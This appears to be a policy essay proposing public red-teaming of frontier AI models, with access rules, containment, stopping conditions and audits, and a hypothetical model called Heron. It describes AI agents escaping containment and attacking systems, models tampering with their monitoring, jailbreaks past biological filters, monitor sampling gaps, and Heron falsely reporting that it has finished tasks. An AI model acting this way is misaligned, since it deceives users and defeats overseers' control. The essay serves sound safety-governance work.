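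Red teaming that waits for a release would now miss some of the most capable models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the internal model that Anthropic had no plans in August to release scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

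Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to red team the safety cases for such models by the time anyone first uses them. He doesn't say that the public should take part.

Testing before release can increase risk if the company uses the model internally in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model working on its company's research could shape the goals of its successors, so stopping their release might be too late. Delay also gives the company private use of abilities that nobody else can study or prepare for. The post tentatively recommends that companies release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for that research.

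METR and the AI Futures Project agree that internal use is the important step, but a full release exposes the public to much more misuse than a test does. A better compromise is to hold the public test before widespread internal use and make the company wait for the result. Waiting would give the company a reason to keep the test short, so the scheme should also set a minimum length.

Starting public red teaming earlier would achieve little, because halfway through the first stage of training a model mostly continues text and has no real safeguards to attack. Specialists could still measure the dangerous knowledge in a checkpoint, and the public could comment on the company's forecast and safety case.

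### Who could join, and what could they test?

Kokotajlo gives academics as an example but doesn't say who would choose the 10,000 researchers. If the company chose them, the exercise would be an unusually large third-party test. For it to be public, the organisers would have to publish their entry rules, apply them equally to the company's critics, and let participants publish.

Finding enough people could be difficult, since the largest contests so far have attracted only about 2,000. Requiring academic posts would make this harder and would exclude people like the Melbourne lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's Arena. Checking identities and setting a short practical test would probably work better.

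The terms of access need to be equally clear. Charnock and colleagues point out that the European code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what this means in practice. Kokotajlo asks for access to the models a company uses internally, but doesn't say whether those models should have their safeguards on.

A tester who asks a model without safeguards for harmful material looks just like a criminal. One suggested remedy is to limit each tester's use and have people read about 0.1% of the transcripts, with help from an AI monitor. If 10,000 testers each held 50 conversations a week, the staff would have to read 500, which is manageable. But if one tester's 50 conversations were all malicious and the staff picked transcripts at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of reading any of them, so the AI monitor would have to find most of the suspicious ones.

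It would be safer to give public testers the version of the model with safeguards and let them see its reasoning where possible. They could look for deception, leaks of private data, broken promises, and failures in different languages. Having many testers with varied backgrounds also helps most in these areas.

Vetted specialists should test for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons capabilities, using a version of the model without safeguards. For hacking, the public could attack practice networks with the safeguarded model while specialists measured the model's full ability. The AI Futures Project notes that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusing biological requests harms defenders less than refusing hacking requests does. This supports keeping the biological filters on for public testers even if some of the hacking filters are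 relaxed. A public tester who got past the biological filters would report it privately to the specialists and stop there.

### Containing the model

An agent is harder to contain than a chatbot because it can run programs. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their hacking ability. OpenAI now wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control.

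Public red teamers don't need the combination that failed in July, a strong hacking model with reduced safeguards. Only specialists would need it, and they could work at an isolated site. This is the best reply to the objection that opening a test to thousands of strangers, some of whom might help the model escape, looks reckless if a company can lose control of its own test.

The public test would still need strict conditions. The weights should stay on the developer's computers, and agents should have access only to practice systems with no connection to the internet. Each participant's agents should run separately from the others, because OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to organise their attack. Before the test opens, an outside security team should use the same model to try to break out, because even a good design can be set up wrongly. A misconfiguration by a third party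 caused three of Anthropic's incidents.

Someone independent of the company should also be able to halt the test, because the company's own staff might hesitate to do so if a launch depended on finishing on time.

### What to publish, and what should stop a run

Kokotajlo's proposal would keep the public informed about internal models, rather than providing one report at launch. Frequent updates matter when models change quickly. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz thinks even a month is now quite a long delay.

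As soon as the test ends, the organisers could publish how many people took part and how often they succeeded. They could say immediately that a serious finding exists, unless specialists think the news would help attackers before anyone could prepare. Participants could describe their methods in general terms after a fix, or after the European code's usual maximum of 30 business days. The full prompts and harmful answers might have to stay secret longer.

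Kokotajlo's proposal doesn't let outsiders stop anything. He accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from more people. Pachocki goes further and proposes common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In the trial version, a regulator would decide.

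A crowd will almost certainly find something wrong, since every model in the large contests failed at least sometimes. If one successful attack were enough to stop a run, no run would ever finish. The rule has to depend on the kind of failure:

- **Release stops** if specialists confirm a dangerous capability and testers find a repeatable way past the safeguards that protect it.
- **Internal use stops** if the model tampers with its monitoring or tries to influence its own training.
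- **Training stops** if the model gets out of its isolated environment, or if its abilities go beyond what the company's security can protect.

The company should publish its red-teaming rules before training. Nathan Labenz got no such rules from OpenAI when he tested GPT-4, so he couldn't know whether his findings would count.

### Theft, rivals, cost and delay

Testers who send questions to a model don't receive its weights, but they could train a copy on its answers. Thieves could also take over testers' accounts. If that happened to one account in 500 each month, a test with 10,000 participants would have 20 accounts stolen a month. Tight limits on each account's use would keep any one tester or thief from learning much, and the company could watch for groups of accounts working together.

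Rivals are a harder problem. Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make them race harder, but he now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can. He adds that foreign governments will find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb while it was kept secret from Congress. This argument is weaker for other American companies, which probably don't spy on one another as effectively. A rule that applied to every frontier company would at least avoid putting the most open one at a disadvantage. The organisers could also forbid participants to use the model for AI development, though this would be hard to enforce perfectly.

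The cost seems affordable for the largest companies. If each of 10,000 participants used $1,000 worth of the model, usage would cost $10 million, plus prizes and staff. A small developer might struggle to pay this, which is another reason to apply the requirement only to models near the frontier.

A four-week test would delay internal use, and a month matters more now that progress is faster. But companies sometimes wait much longer than that to release a model, for their own reasons. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it four months later, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic could have run a public test in that time without delaying the release.

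### Frontier AI auditing

The main alternative is to let a few experts see much more. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone isn't enough for well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. The auditors they propose would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models, how it allocates computing power and who makes its safety decisions. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

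They propose four levels of assurance, and recommend the first as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when those conditions changed.

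Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a step in this direction. According to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of its research is done by AI.

An auditor can learn things that no crowd could, such as whether a company ignored a warning or gave its safety team less computing power than it had promised. But a small audit team is unlikely to try the hundreds of thousands of attacks that a contest produces, and readers have to trust its judgement. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic had to do so without most of the best evidence.

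Auditors could also make mistakes or become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods between jobs in auditing and industry, new ways of paying auditors, and an independent body to supervise them. These safeguards are worth having, but they don't let the public test the auditors' conclusions for itself.

Audits and public tests work better together. Auditors could check that the crowd received the same model the company uses, that the containment worked, and that the company fixed the problems people found. If the crowd broke safeguards that the auditors had called strong, that would also be evidence about how reliable the auditors are. If a company could do only one, an audit would be more useful for questions about internal use, and a public test would be more useful for checking safeguards before release.

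### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company plans a model, Heron, that will need 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is below California's threshold but above the 10²⁵ that would require notice under the combined trigger. The table gives one possible schedule.

| Stage | Who tests | What they test | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two months before training** | Nobody yet, but anyone may comment | The forecast, safety case and rules for stopping | All three documents immediately, with marked redactions |
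| **During training** | Auditors and a government institute | Checkpoints, security and containment | Within two weeks, whether Heron qualifies for public testing |
| **Four weeks before wide internal use** | 10,000 members of the public | The version with safeguards | Overall results when the test ends, and methods in general terms after fixes or 30 business days |
| **The same four weeks** | 40 vetted specialists | The version without safeguards, at an isolated site | Whether a serious danger exists and roughly how great it is, once specialists judge this safe to publish |
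| **Before release** | Auditors, specialists and a smaller public group | The final version, including earlier successful attacks | Results on the day of release |

In the second week, participants find that Heron sometimes falsely reports to users that it has finished a task. The company retrains it, and the organisers publish how often this happened before and after retraining. The run continues because this isn't one of the failures that would stop it under the rules.

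In the third week, the specialists conclude that Heron could give substantial help with a biological weapon. A participant then finds a jailbreak that gets past the biological filters on most attempts, and reports it privately. Together, these findings meet the condition for stopping release. The organisers announce that they have found a serious biological risk and a weakness in the safeguards, but withhold the jailbreak and Heron's answers.

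The company strengthens the filters and argues before the regulator's panel that they are now good enough. The red teamers show that variations of the jailbreak still work in one out of 50 attempts. The panel advises against release but allows a small group of employees to use Heron for work on better filters, under monitoring that the auditors have checked. The company still has to guard Heron's weights as carefully as if it had released the model, because a thief could remove the filters.
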